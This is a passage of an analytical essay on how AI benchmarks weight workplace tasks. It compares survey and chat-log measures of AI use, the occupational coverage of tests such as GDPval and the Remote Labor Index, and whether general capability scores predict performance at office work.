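Although 81 per cent of computer programmers use AI, fewer than 70 per cent use it for any single task. In the occupations with the most AI users, people use it for different parts of the job. An evaluation that represents programmers' use of AI would therefore need to include several of their tasks.

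Workers doing the same task also differ a great deal in whether they use AI for it. The task explains about 11 per cent of this variation. The task and the individual worker together explain 44 per cent, and age, sex, race and education account for little of the increase. Experience may be part of the reason, since workers who already used AI six months earlier use it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs, though early users may simply be keener. If experience matters, usage weights will keep changing as people learn, even if the models stay the same.

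### Why the survey and the logs disagree

Let $\omega_t$ be task $t$'s share of all the tasks that workers do, $a_t$ its adoption rate and $k_t$ the number of chats that one use takes. In a log that covered every worker, the task's share of chats would be

$$c_t = \frac{\omega_t\, a_t\, k_t}{\sum_j \omega_j\, a_j\, k_j}$$

A task can make up a large share of logged chats because many people do it ($\omega_t$), most of them use AI for it ($a_t$), or each use takes many chats ($k_t$). A log shows only the product of these three factors. The survey measures $\omega_t$ and $a_t$ separately and counts each worker's use of AI for a task once, which amounts to setting every $k_t$ to 1.

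Bick and colleagues compared the survey's shares of AI use with those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft logs across O\*NET's 332 intermediate activities. The survey shares had a correlation of 0.11 with OpenAI's log, 0.34 with Anthropic's and 0.10 with Microsoft's. Correlations between the logs were also low, ranging from 0.08 to 0.38. The ten largest activities made up 22 per cent of AI use in the survey, but 46 per cent in Anthropic's log, 53 per cent in OpenAI's and 61 per cent in Microsoft's.

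The next table shows the largest activity in each source. Its last column gives the share of US workers whose occupation includes the activity in O\*NET.

| Activity | Survey | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit written materials or documents | 0.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Design computer systems or applications | 2.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 11.5% |
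| Gather information from paper or digital sources | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% | 6.6% |
| Direct organizational operations or activities | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 43.0% |

These figures come from the August 2026 version of the paper. Some citations of the study instead report that editing belongs to occupations employing 1.6 per cent of workers, and that the top 5 per cent of tasks account for 19 per cent of use in the survey and 57 per cent in chats. The 19 per cent figure cannot be right for the August version, where ten activities, or 3 per cent of the list, account for 22 per cent of use.

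Far more than 2.4 per cent of workers edit documents, but O\*NET lists editing separately for only a few occupations. It usually treats editing as part of a larger duty, such as preparing a legal document or writing up research. A model that classifies chats has the text but usually not the user's job, so it tends to assign the label for the basic activity. Suppose ten lawyers, ten nurses and ten estate agents each ask a chatbot to tidy up a paragraph. In the survey, they might report using AI for legal documents, patient records and property listings, while the classifier could record all 30 requests as editing.

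The error grows when researchers convert tasks back into occupations. They would assign the 30 requests to editors and the few other occupations whose task lists include editing, and none to nurses. Bick and colleagues warn that several studies of AI and employment use occupation shares calculated this way.

The low correlations somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. A single activity accounts for 50 to 64 per cent of the squared differences between the survey and each log. Rank correlations, which limit the influence of very large shares, are between 0.35 and 0.57. Grouping the activities into 37 broader ones raises the ordinary correlation to 0.54 for both OpenAI and Anthropic, but only to 0.21 for Microsoft. Some of the remaining gap may reflect different users or dates. The Microsoft chats are from 2024 and the Anthropic data were released in March 2025, both before the first of these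 survey waves.

The survey's labels are better for forecasting effects on jobs because they show whose work is changing, but the logs' labels are often better for writing test questions. An evaluator can test whether a model edits a paragraph well, whereas "direct organizational operations" could mean almost anything a manager does. The survey still suggests that a test of common work should be broad. Ten activities would make up most of the score in a test weighted by Microsoft's shares, while the top ten would make up less than a quarter in one weighted by the survey's shares.

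### Predicting who adopts

Adoption rates can also be used to check the exposure ratings. Across occupations, the 2021 index by Felten, Raj and Seamans explains 53 per cent of the variation in adoption in 2025 and 2026, while the 2018 machine-learning ratings explain less than 1 per cent. The 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues explain about 5 per cent if only tasks that a chatbot can speed up without extra software count as exposed, and 50 per cent if tasks that need extra software also count in full. However, counting those tasks in full gives some occupations far too high a score.

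Receptionists have the largest shortfall in AI use. Their exposure predicts that 54 per cent use AI, but only 8 per cent do. The prediction for customer service representatives is 61 per cent, about twice the actual rate. Bick and colleagues suggest that rules on confidential data, fixed procedures and limited technical skills hold back AI use in clerical work. Among chief executives, who can largely decide how they work, 80 per cent use AI, compared with a predicted 52 per cent.

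Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, argue that exposure measures only AI's absolute advantage, or how well it can do a task. Whether adoption pays also depends on what the AI costs to use and on how much the worker produces for their wage. In simplified form, AI is worth using for a task when

$$\frac{\text{AI's output}}{\text{cost of using AI}} > \frac{\text{worker's output}}{\text{worker's wage}}$$

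Suppose an AI produces 40 units of work for €20 (2 units per euro), including the cost of the time someone spends checking it. Using the AI saves money compared with a worker who produces 60 units for €40 (1.5 per euro), but not compared with one who produces 60 units for €20 (3 per euro). The AI is equally capable in both cases, and an exposure rating would be the same for both.

Lindenlaub and colleagues build an index by estimating how productive workers are relative to their pay, converting exposure ratings into AI productivity, and inferring the cost of using AI for each task from where people use it. The index explains almost 60 per cent of the variation in AI use across German occupations, compared with 14 per cent for a model that uses exposure alone. The two give substantially different results for about 30 per cent of workers.

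The result is good evidence that capability alone is a poor basis for forecasting use. The 60 per cent measures fit, not forecasting accuracy, and some of that fit is built in because the costs are estimated from the same kind of adoption data that the index then has to explain. Exposure also explains unusually little in the German data. In the United States, the best exposure index explains 53 per cent without any information on costs or wages, so the new index might have a much smaller advantage there. An evaluator could test it fairly by estimating the costs from one year's survey and predicting the next year's adoption.

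### Work that people no longer give to colleagues

An adoption rate does not show how much of a task the AI does. For Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed US adults in July 2026 about ten common office tasks from O\*NET. Twenty per cent said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Data analysis was the most common of these tasks, at 7.1 per cent of respondents, followed by reading work documents (5.7 per cent) and maintaining records (5.3 per cent).

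This is closer to a measure of economic disruption than a count of chats is, because someone else used to do the work. It still does not show that anyone lost a job or a contract, since the coworker may have moved on to something else.

Among workers who do each task, the share using AI ranged from 25 per cent for maintaining records to 57 per cent for designing computer systems or software. Most used it for only part of the task. AI did most or all of the work for 10 per cent of those who design systems or software, and for under 7 per cent of those who do any of the other tasks.

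Workers reported saving time on 37 per cent of the tasks where AI did part of the work and 53 per cent of those where it did most or all. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before, though Epoch AI notes that people may be doing more of the task or doing it better in those cases. Workers used 66 per cent of AI outputs with at most minor edits, but only 6 per cent with no changes. These figures are a weak guide to success rates, because a hurried worker may accept a report without noticing that a total is wrong.

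### How reliable are the answers?

Surveys rely on people knowing when they use AI and understanding the question in the same way. Some people may not count the suggestions an email program makes as they type, so Bick and colleagues treat their adoption rates as a lower bound. How the question defines AI can matter even more. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) describes the German survey that Lindenlaub and colleagues used, which covered nearly 10,000 employees in the second half of 2024. It found that 64 per cent used AI at work, almost twice the US figure for August 2024. The German questions covered any AI tool, including ones that process speech or images, while the US question concerned only generative AI, and this difference could easily account for much of the gap.

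The sample can also be unrepresentative in ways that weighting does not fix. Bick and colleagues use an opt-in panel, whose members signed up online and receive a few dollars or less per survey. The researchers weight the answers to match official figures on age, education, occupation and other characteristics, but people who take online surveys may be more comfortable with new software than others in the same job. Among graduates in the sample, those with degrees in computing, mathematics and statistics are the most over-represented. However, the survey's estimate of ChatGPT use is close to that of a survey that selected random addresses and included people without internet access.

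Ipsos also recruits its panel from random addresses, so its results give a rough check on the task rates. Its figure of 57 per cent for designing systems or software is close to Bick and colleagues' 52 per cent for a similar activity. The surveys differ in dates and wording, so the match is only modest evidence that the rate for this one task is accurate.

Survey results for individual occupations often rest on small samples. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) found only 143 occupations with at least 20 respondents in its adoption data, though O\*NET describes more than 900. Bick and colleagues report an adoption rate of 61 per cent for construction equipment operators, three times what exposure predicts. If that group is near the minimum size of 20, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way, even before allowing for weighting, and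 chance could explain much of the gap. The overall ranking of occupations is more stable, since occupation rates in different waves correlate at about 0.8.

Answers about frequency are also coarse. A worker who uses AI for one report a week and another who uses it for every report may both say they use it "regularly". The German survey offered five answers from "never" to "always", and Arntz and colleagues found that only 20 per cent of employees used AI frequently. In the October 2026 survey behind Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), the highest answer for days of use in the past week is "5 or more days", which does not distinguish one question each working day from eight hours of continuous use.

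### A task weight from survey data

A survey designed for evaluators would ask how many hours people spent on each task last week, whether they used AI for it, and how much of the work the AI did. For task $t$, let $H_t$ be the total hours that the workforce spends on it, $a_t$ the share of those hours worked by people who use AI for the task, and $f_t$ the share of their work that the AI does. $H_t$ alone gives workforce weighting, while a usage weight measured in work would be

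$$w_t = \frac{H_t\, a_t\, f_t}{\sum_j H_j\, a_j\, f_j}$$

The table uses invented figures for an economy with three tasks.

| Task | Hours (millions) | AI users' share | Share done by AI | Workforce weight | Usage weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing reports | 100 | 50% | 30% | 22% | 29% |
| Answering customers | 300 | 20% | 30% | 67% | 35% |
| Designing software | 50 | 60% | 60% | 11% | 35% |

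Usage weights would suit a forecast of disruption over the next year, because they describe work that AI already does. Workforce weights would be better for a longer forecast, since adoption is still rising. The two could converge in customer service, where the survey found that people who do not use AI spend 240 million hours answering customers. A usage log would not include those hours, but a model good enough at this task could affect more work there than in the other two tasks combined.

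Existing surveys cover only parts of this formula. Bick and colleagues measure whether people do a task but not how long they spend on it, and Epoch AI measures the share of a task that AI does, but only for ten tasks. Limiting each worker to ten activities also tends to hide minor duties such as editing, which may add up to many hours across the economy.

With samples of this size, an evaluator could set weights for O\*NET's few dozen broad activities more reliably than for thousands of tasks. Usage logs could then be used to set weights within each activity. For example, if the evaluator used the survey to allocate 350 of a test's 1,000 questions to customer service, the logs could show how many should be about refunds and how many about late deliveries.

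## Which tasks benchmarks contain

An evaluator can only weight tasks that are in the benchmark. If it includes no task that involves writing a staff appraisal, appraisals have a weight of zero, however much of managers' time they take. The people who build benchmarks therefore decide much of the weighting when they collect tasks.

### Agent benchmarks and US jobs

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares the 72,342 tasks in 43 AI agent benchmarks with the work of 1,016 US occupations. AI agents are systems that work through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser. The comparison uses two lists from O\*NET. The domain list divides work into 23 job families, such as legal work, and then into occupations and tasks. The skill list has 41 general activities that occur across jobs, such as getting information.

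GPT-5 read each benchmark task alongside both lists and picked every entry that applied. It matched 91.2 per cent of tasks to at least one domain and 95.5 per cent to at least one skill. Human annotators reviewed its choices for 90 of the tasks and agreed with about nine in ten. A larger check, described in an appendix, found slightly higher agreement. The annotators graded the model's answers instead of labelling the tasks from scratch, which may have made them more lenient. Some disagreements had no right answer. For example, building a music recommendation system could count as media work or as computing.

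Wang and colleagues define coverage as the share of entries in a list that match at least one benchmark task. Together the 43 benchmarks cover 56.5 per cent of the domain list and 85.4 per cent of the skill list. The domain figures are all multiples of one twenty-third, so they evidently count whole job families, and a single question about a contract would be enough to cover legal work. Coverage therefore shows whether the benchmarks include a kind of work, but not how much weight they give it.

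For the amount, the researchers counted the matches in each job family. Computing and mathematics had by far the most, although Wang and colleagues put its share of US employment at only 7.6 per cent. (The lower figure in *Who Uses AI?* would make the mismatch larger.) Three other families do most of their work on computers but hardly appear:

| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark matches |
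|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Benchmarks cover skills just as unevenly. They concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1 and 2.4 per cent of employment when each occupation is weighted by how important the activity is to it. Few benchmark tasks involve dealing with other people, though most jobs do.

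These shares come from a sample of the 72,342 tasks. Wang and colleagues stopped drawing tasks from a benchmark once new ones added little coverage, so WorkArena, with 16,833 tasks, and SWE-bench, a programming test with 2,294, each supplied 300. The shares also don't account for how widely each benchmark is used. Different sampling or weighting would change the percentages, but only a very large change would bring management's percentage close to its share of the payroll.

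### Why there is so much programming

Wang and colleagues attribute benchmarks' focus on programming to convenience. A programming task is easy to describe completely, and a computer can check the result by running the code. A manager's decision about which of two projects to cancel, by contrast, may have no agreed answer, and its effects may take a year to appear. The same properties that make programming tasks convenient also make them easy to learn in Acemoglu's sense, so benchmarks may over-represent the work at which AI improves fastest.

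Whether benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work depends on where the errors are. In the recorded attempts that Wang and colleagues analysed, agents did best at self-contained reasoning and producing output, and worse at finding information and coordinating with others. Benchmarks contain too little coordination, which would make them too optimistic, but they contain plenty of information gathering, which would have the opposite effect.

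One reply to the criticism is that programming skill carries over to other work. An agent that can write code can also clean up a sales spreadsheet or compare two ledgers, so a programming test may also predict performance in other job families. Wang and colleagues accept that software can speed up work in many fields but argue that general programming tests leave out what is particular to each field. For example, a script can add up a supplier's invoices, but the accounts department still has to decide which disputed invoice to pay for the sake of the relationship. Determining how far skill carries over requires comparing scores, because a list of tasks cannot show it.

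### Benchmarks and common requests

A benchmark can also miss what people ask chatbots to do. In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) took work tasks that ChatGPT could greatly speed up, drawn from a survey of Danish workers, and grouped them into six capabilities. They then sorted the 100 most common tasks in Anthropic's usage data, which made up about half of all use, into the same six capabilities. Finally, they listed about 20 benchmarks that seven AI developers cite when they release models, searched for others, and chose the best for each capability.

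| Capability | Share of use | Example | Best benchmark found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | Find out why some code won't run | WebDev Arena |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | Check a report for tone and clarity | None |
| Generation | 25.5% | Write a product description for a shop | Chatbot Arena (creative writing) |
| Summarisation | 16.6% | Reduce an article to three points | MRCR |
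| Information retrieval | 16.6% | Name the author of *Macbeth* | SimpleQA |
| Data structuring | 4.0% | Convert a reference list to another style | None |

The examples come from *What are people actually doing with AI?*, Miller's University of Sydney summary for general readers. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one task can use several capabilities.

Miller and Tang count correcting errors in software, one of the most common tasks, as both technical assistance and reviewing work. SWE-bench already tests this task, so the gap for reviewing work is smaller than it looks. Their evidence of a gap is stronger for ordinary documents, since in mid-2025 they could find no widely used test of whether a model gives good feedback on an email or a report. They also judged benchmarks on whether the tests measure the time or effort a user saves, and almost none did.

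Chatbot Arena comes closest to sampling from users directly. Visitors type in their own prompts and vote for the better of two answers, so tasks are weighted roughly by how often the site's own visitors ask for them. Miller and Tang point out that the prompts are not public and that nobody knows who the voters are. So an outsider cannot compare the mix of tasks with that of a workforce or another chatbot.

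### GDPval

Since 2025, several groups have built tests from work that people were paid to do. The best known is OpenAI's *GDPval*, for which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US gross domestic product. In each sector they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. An occupation counted as mostly digital if GPT-4o classed at least 60 per cent of its O\*NET tasks as digital, with tasks weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. This produced 44 occupations, which together earn about $3 trillion a year.

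Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually with files attached, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Reviewers checked each task about five times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI has published 220 of them, five for each occupation.

To grade a model, another professional from the same occupation compares its work with the human expert's, with both unlabelled. One comparison takes over an hour on average. The model's score is either the share of comparisons it wins or the share it wins or ties. Grok's answers sometimes mentioned Grok by name, so the comparison is not perfectly blind. Two experts judging the same work agree 71 per cent of the time, so the result depends a fair amount on who does the grading.

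The win rate also counts every loss the same, however bad the work is. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 lost, they most often rated its work as usable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 3 per cent of the losses as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and insults to customers. Stakes weighting would separate these cases.

GDPval gives every occupation the same weight, although its name suggests weighting by economic output. Each occupation makes up 2.3 per cent of the score, whether it has 50,000 workers or three million. GDPval uses O\*NET's frequency ratings only to help decide which occupations are digital. The selection rule adds another distortion, because it leaves out the sixth-largest occupation in a big sector even if its total pay exceeds that of the largest in a small sector.

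The experts chose the tasks within each occupation. An automatic check flagged any that looked as if they would take only five minutes, and the median task in the full set takes four hours. The 220 public tasks cover 208 of the 1,470 O\*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues list for comparison, or 14 per cent. The researchers also estimated each task's value by multiplying its hours by the occupation's median wage. Values in the public set range from about $13 to $4,114, so weighting tasks by value would count the most valuable task more than 300 times as heavily as the least valuable.

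### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses whole freelance projects. The researchers hired freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work, then added some projects from elsewhere. Each of the 240 projects has a written brief, the input files and the professional's delivered work. Examples include a set of animations for new earphones and a floor plan with six furniture layouts. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

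An agent passes if its work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. Three evaluators judge each project and the majority decides. The researchers had tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. Evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, partly because most of the AI work had obvious faults, such as an eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes. Agreement may fall as agents improve, and they have improved quickly. The best agent passed 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that newer models pass far more.

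The index also has a price-weighted score, the total price of the projects an agent completes. In the first results, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5 per cent of projects but earned only 1.2 per cent of the money available, because the projects it passed were cheaper than average. Grok 4 passed more projects than GPT-5 (2.1 against 1.7 per cent) but earned less ($858 against $1,180). Each agent passed only a handful of projects, so the order could be due to luck, but equal weights and price weights can rank real agents differently.

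Mazeika and colleagues excluded from their test work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, work whose results take time to appear, and most legal work, which contains personal information. They also left out content writing and related categories because they judged that AI could already do many of those projects. Leaving these out makes the test better at measuring progress, but a worse estimate of how much freelance work AI can do. If writing made up a fifth of all freelance projects, and AI could do 80 per cent of those but only 2.5 per cent of the rest, the overall rate would be 18 per cent, while a test without writing would give 2.5 per cent.

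The projects also do not follow the volume of trade on Upwork, because the researchers posted one job advertisement for each eligible category, regardless of how many clients buy that kind of work. Their comparison with the wider market also counts categories rather than jobs, and they note that the jobs themselves lean more towards software. They did not use O\*NET, because its activities are too general to tell freelance projects apart and its occupations describe continuing duties.

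### Tests built from O\*NET tasks

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT (2026) aimed for breadth instead. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, they tested 41 models on 6,648 O\*NET tasks. They first used GPT-4 to remove tasks where it estimated that AI would cut the time needed by less than 10 per cent. They then wrote up to two text versions of each remaining task in their sample, 12,078 in all, and had five of the models attempt each version. People with experience of the job discarded unrealistic versions and rated the answers from 1 to 9 according to what a manager would think of them. A score of 7 or more means the manager could use the answer without edits.

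By that standard the models succeeded 60 per cent of the time. Success rates ranged from 49.8 per cent in legal work to 69.0 per cent in installation, maintenance and repair. The 69.0 per cent figure covers only the text-based parts of that work, such as repair reports.

Mertens and colleagues call their tasks representative, and raters did check this for individual tasks. But the average counts each answer equally, regardless of how many people do the task or how long they spend on it. Weighting the job families by employment could move the overall figure by at most about ten percentage points, provided the task weights within each family stayed the same, because a weighted average must lie between the lowest and highest family results. Raising the pass mark has a larger effect. Success falls to 49.7 per cent if the answer has to match an average worker's, and to 27 per cent if it has to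 be better.

Other new tests use different rules for choosing tasks:

- *JobBench* (2026) has 130 tasks from 35 occupations, chosen because workers in a survey of more than 1,500 wanted to hand that kind of work to AI. This favours work that people dislike, which may be neither common nor well paid.
- *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) takes O\*NET tasks that appear in records of AI use and turns them into workplace scenarios with software tools.
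- *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) introduces GDPWorks, 83 tasks from 36 occupations that GDPval lacks. It states plainly that the set "is not a GDP-weighted sample".
- *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) links questions about business to O\*NET activities. It has 114 questions relevant to economists, but they adequately cover only two of the ten activities that matter in the job. The average score of 0.88 on those questions is therefore weak evidence about the other eight.

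### Real tasks without real frequencies

Taking tasks from real work makes each one more realistic without making the mix of tasks realistic. The table compares the three largest of these tests with workforce weighting by hours.

| Test | What counts equally | Main departures from workforce weighting |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Each of 44 occupations | Ignores the number of workers and leaves out most short tasks |
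| Remote Labor Index | Each project | Ignores how often clients buy each kind of work and leaves out employees' work |
| Mertens and colleagues | Each rated answer | Ignores employment and hours, and leaves out tasks that GPT-4 thought unsuitable |

Leaving out short tasks can matter as much as the choice of occupations. The next table shows a hypothetical year of an office manager's work and a test that includes only tasks requiring substantial documents.

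| Task | Times a year | Hours each | Share of hours | Share of the test | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a short query | 6,000 | 0.1 | 86% | 0% | 95% |
| Write the monthly report | 12 | 5 | 9% | 50% | 70% |
| Prepare the annual budget | 1 | 40 | 6% | 50% | 40% |

The AI scores 0.55 on the test but 0.90 when tasks are weighted by hours, so the test greatly understates its performance. Some evidence suggests that real tests do too. On GDPval, models won most often on tasks of under two hours and less often as tasks got longer. Mertens and colleagues found a smaller decline, with success about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks that take ten times as long. But short tasks are not always easy for an AI. If the queries depended on knowing the office and its people, and the AI answered only half of them correctly, its hours-weighted score would fall to 0.51.

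An evaluator could correct some of this by reweighting the results. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) does something similar with opinions about which tasks AI agents could take over. It rates each O\*NET task once and weights it separately in every occupation where it appears. An evaluator could weight test scores the same way and use employment figures to weight the occupations.

Small samples limit how far this can go. If all tasks are about equally noisy, a weighted average is as precise as a plain average of

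$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

tasks. With equal weights, GDPval's 220 public tasks count as 220. Suppose that one large occupation deserved 30 per cent of the weight. Its five tasks would then count for 6 per cent each, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ would fall to about 49. A test designed for workforce weighting would avoid this by including more tasks from the larger occupations in the first place.

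### Context, colleagues and unstated goals

When benchmark builders remove part of a task to make it gradable, reweighting cannot restore it. GDPval's requests contain everything the model needs, and graders rated 89 per cent of them as well specified. At work, finding out what the boss wants and where the figures are can be a large part of the job. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of missing context by cutting the requests to 42 per cent of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened requests, and struggled in particular to work out the missing context.

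GDPval also excludes tasks that need conversation, a company's own software or extensive tacit knowledge, which experienced staff have but nobody has written down. The Remote Labor Index instructs agents not to ask questions. A freelancer unsure about a client's taste could send a sketch and ask, so an agent might fail a project under these rules that it could complete in practice. An agent might also pass a project in either test but fail it in practice, because a real client may change the brief halfway through and neither test includes that.

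*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* tries to restore some of the interaction between users and agents by running agents both alone and with a simulated user who steers them. Comparing the results could show how much an agent depends on help, which a test of finished documents cannot show. However, the simulated user may be more patient or better informed than a real colleague.

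Many benchmark tasks are also narrow. Wang and colleagues found that 27 per cent of benchmark tasks need only one skill, while about a third need four or more. Lee argues that the most important effects of AI may come from firms reorganising whole workflows, with some staff moving from doing the work to checking it. Narrow tasks do not test for these effects.

The missing work also limits what anyone can infer from a good score. Let $C$ be the share of working time that a test's tasks represent and $\bar s$ the model's weighted score on them. Since success on the rest could be anything from 0 to 1, the score for all work lies between

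$$C\bar s \quad \text{and} \quad C\bar s + (1 - C)$$

If a test represented 40 per cent of working time and a model scored 80 per cent on it, the model's success rate across all work could be anywhere from 32 to 92 per cent. Even a rough test of the meetings, phone calls and partly explained requests in the other 60 per cent would narrow that range, while harder questions about the same 40 per cent would not.

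## Whether scores on hard problems predict performance at ordinary work

If scores on hard problems predicted how well a model does ordinary work, an evaluator could skip many tests of that work. The prediction is more likely to hold if a single general ability determines most scores, in which case the task weights hardly affect how models rank. If abilities are uneven, a model can get better at proving theorems without getting better at processing invoices. Researchers test for a general ability by trying to explain all of a model's scores with one number.

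### One number per model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The predicted score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

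The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope sets how fast the score rises with capability. A program searches for the values that bring the predictions closest to the real scores, without using information about which benchmarks are hard or when a model came out. Only differences between $C_m$ and $D_b$ matter, so the researchers set the zero point at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning.

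If this equation held exactly, every score would rise with $C_m$, so any average with positive weights would rank the models by $C_m$. The weights would still affect the size of the overall score. Suppose a mathematics test has a difficulty of 1 and an office test has a difficulty of 3, both with a slope of 2. A model with a capability of 2 scores 0.88 on mathematics and 0.12 on office work, while a model with a capability of 3 scores 0.98 and 0.50. The second model leads under any weights, but its overall score could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.98.

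The equation fits the real scores fairly well, explaining on average 71 per cent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81 per cent on those with more than 40. Some of the remaining variation is related to which company made the model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

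Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it scales so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. These gaps are small compared with the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which came out about a year apart. The choice of weights can therefore change which of two current models ranks higher, but it matters little when comparing a new model with a much older one.

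### Why scores rise together

Correlations between pairs of benchmarks support a similar conclusion. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same subject and 0.68 between benchmarks in different subjects. If scores follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.68 means that two benchmarks rank a random pair of models in opposite orders roughly a quarter of the time.

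The disagreement is probably more frequent among models of the same age, which are usually the ones a buyer is choosing between. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test, so including them raises the correlations. Similarly, taller children are better at arithmetic in a group aged five to fifteen, but height barely predicts arithmetic skill in a class of ten-year-olds.

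Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for further dimensions. This method finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for the most variation. The first component captures about half of the variance and has positive weights on the benchmarks that dominate it. The second is much weaker and only borderline significant, but it is directly relevant to the choice between mathematics and office work. Its largest positive weight is on The Agent Company, a test set in a simulated workplace, and it also has positive weights on tests of computer use. It has negative weights on image tests and on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Claude models scored highest on this component and GPT-5 lowest. The analysis filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which may have made the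 benchmarks look more alike than they are.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability improves performance on everything. In the "contingent" one, skills are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The difference matters for forecasting because, in the contingent case, getting better at proving theorems doesn't make a model better at handling invoices unless its developer also trains it on invoices.

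Epoch AI still listed this as an open question in August 2026. Models had improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers had probably not trained them on, which suggests that skill carries over to tasks they weren't trained on. But developers were also spending heavily on training data for particular industries, which suggests that this carryover is limited.

Other researchers have found different numbers of abilities. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023, one that found three abilities (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one that found a single ability. It argues that such analyses can mislead if the tests do not cover the relevant abilities. This is a serious problem for any conclusion about ordinary work, because an analysis cannot detect, for example, a separate ability for handling clients if none of the tests involves a client. Ho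 and colleagues say their 38 benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and the collection includes neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index, the tests of paid work described earlier.

The single number also depends on task weights that nobody chose. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. A collection with many mathematics tests therefore produces a "general" capability score that partly reflects mathematical ability.

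### The same models on mathematics and office work

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) allows a more direct comparison because it reports five models' scores on both FrontierMath Tier 4 and AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. The last column adds Remote Labor Index results from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and, for Fable 5, from the Center for AI Safety.

| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | AutomationBench | Remote Labor Index |
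|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 41.4% | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 31.4% | 17.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 17.4% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 18.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 26.9% | – |

The best model at mathematics is also the best at both kinds of work, as we would expect if all three depended on one general ability. The other models rank differently from test to test. Opus 5, for example, is last at mathematics but third at business workflows. In a weighted average of the mathematics and business workflow scores, Fable 5 beats Opus 5 only if mathematics has more than about 39 per cent of the weight. Fable 5.1 scored the same as Fable 5 at mathematics but did nearly twice as well at business workflows, so a buyer who looked only at the mathematics score would have missed the improvement.

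Opus 5 also outscores Fable 5 on GDPval's tasks. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a lead of more than 100 points on GDPval-AA v2, a version that rates models on the Elo scale used in chess. Under the usual Elo formula, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 per cent of comparisons.

The ranking of two models on a single test of office work can depend on how it is scored. Anthropic reports that on AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 by 66.1 to 61.2 per cent when graders use a checklist, but trails it by 15 Elo points. This fits the judgement in the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Fable 5.2 is no better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes but much better for long or difficult ones. Fable 5.2 also passes almost twice as many projects as Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, whose projects take a professional many hours.

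### How scores have risen since 2025

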